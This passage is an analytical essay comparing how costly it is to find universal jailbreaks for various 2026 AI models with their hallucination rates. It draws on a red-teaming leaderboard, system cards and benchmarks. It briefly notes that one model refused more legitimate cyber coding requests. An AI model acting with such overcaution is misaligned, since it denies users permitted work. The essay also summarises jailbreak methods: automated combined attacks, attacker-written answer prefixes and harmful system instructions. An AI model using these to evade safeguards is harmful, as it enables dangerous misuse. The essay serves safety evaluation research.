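The most uniform jailbreak comparison of models released in 2026 is *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI. FAR.AI attacked four models under identical conditions in several areas, including chemical, biological and cyber threats. Its automated toolkit combined parts of known attacks and ran several hundred thousand prompts. FAR.AI calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area, and estimates what it would cost an attacker to find one.

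The table lists these costs alongside hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience. The rate for Claude Fable 5 comes from the Hacker News comment, the rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro from CodingFleet, and the rate for Gemini 4 Argon from Artificial Analysis. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 48% | none found, more than $14,000 |
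| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | none found, more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | less than $300 |
| Grok 4.5 | – | $58 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% (revised question set) | – |

Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have almost the same hallucination rate, but a universal jailbreak for Fable would cost at least 45 times as much as one for Gemini. If over-compliance is the main cause of both failures, something else must account for the difference in jailbreak cost.

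That factor may lie outside the model. FAR.AI counts a model's trained refusals, filters on its input and output, and monitors that read its reasoning as safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that prompts flagged by Fable 5's classifiers never reached the model. API users received a refusal, while in Anthropic's own apps an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

A separate classifier that blocks attacks can hide how often the model itself would comply. If a model complies with 40% of attacks and the classifier stops 95% of those attacks, the attack success rate is 0.40 × 0.05 = 2%. Another model that complies equally often but has no classifier would have a rate of 40%, and the two could hallucinate equally often. Instructions can also affect how a model handles harmful requests. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 handled them better on Anthropic's website, where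 the model's instructions include safety rules.

Fallback to another model can also affect hallucination scores. Artificial Analysis labels its results for Claude Fable 5.1 "Default Fallback", so another model may have answered some of the questions.

Two complete pairs are too few for a rank correlation, which would need at least six. Reaching six would require hallucination rates for GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 and jailbreak costs for newer models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. Developers' documents do not always supply such figures. The limitations list in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* model card mentions both hallucination and jailbreak resistance but gives no rate for either.

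Scores from another leaderboard are not a safe substitute. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third for security with a score of 93.3, just behind Claude Haiku 5.5 at 94.6. Either xAI greatly strengthened its safeguards after Grok 4.5, or the two leaderboards measure different things.

### Successive versions of the same model

Comparing versions from one developer removes some of the differences between companies. In Google's Gemini series, the two failures seem to have improved at different times. Berenstein found that Gemini 3 Pro resisted jailbreaks better than Google's earlier models but showed little or no improvement in hallucination over Gemini 1.5 Pro. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate also barely changed, from 88.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 88.0% for Gemini 3 Pro.

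The hallucination rate then fell to 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks for that model cheaply. The large fall in hallucination therefore did not make the model secure, though Phare and FAR.AI used different attacks, so their results can't be used to tell whether it was easier or harder to jailbreak than Gemini 3 Pro. The change from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro is clearer evidence that the two failure rates can move separately, because Giskard measured both models' jailbreak resistance with the same test.

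OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes substantially fewer factual errors. In the card's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. These tests ran without production classifiers, so they measure the model more directly than FAR.AI's costs do.

But some of these tests favour a newer model. OpenAI created the card's fixed set of jailbreak prompts by instructing attacker models to defeat earlier GPT models, and it tested hallucination on conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models. Suppose an old and a new model each get 20% of questions wrong, independently of each other. If researchers keep only the questions the old model got wrong, the new model will get just 20% of them wrong, compared with 100% for the old one, although the two are equally accurate.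 The same selection can make a new model look harder to jailbreak.

This can't explain all of Astra's improvement, because the model also did better against attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training and that adapted their prompts over several turns. OpenAI attributes this to new robustness training, in which the model practises against automated attackers. Nothing in the card suggests that this training also caused the fall in factual errors.

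Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6 and resisted misuse better overall, but was slightly more vulnerable when an attacker wrote the beginning of its answer or gave it harmful system instructions. In cyber-related coding tests, it refused malicious requests much more reliably but also refused more legitimate ones. A general increase in caution could therefore explain some of the improvement in both hallucination and misuse resistance, but not the increased vulnerability to those two attacks.

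When both rates fall between versions, the simplest explanation is often that the developer worked on both problems. Work on one problem does not necessarily help with others. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites recent studies in which training to improve one aspect of responsible AI, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse.
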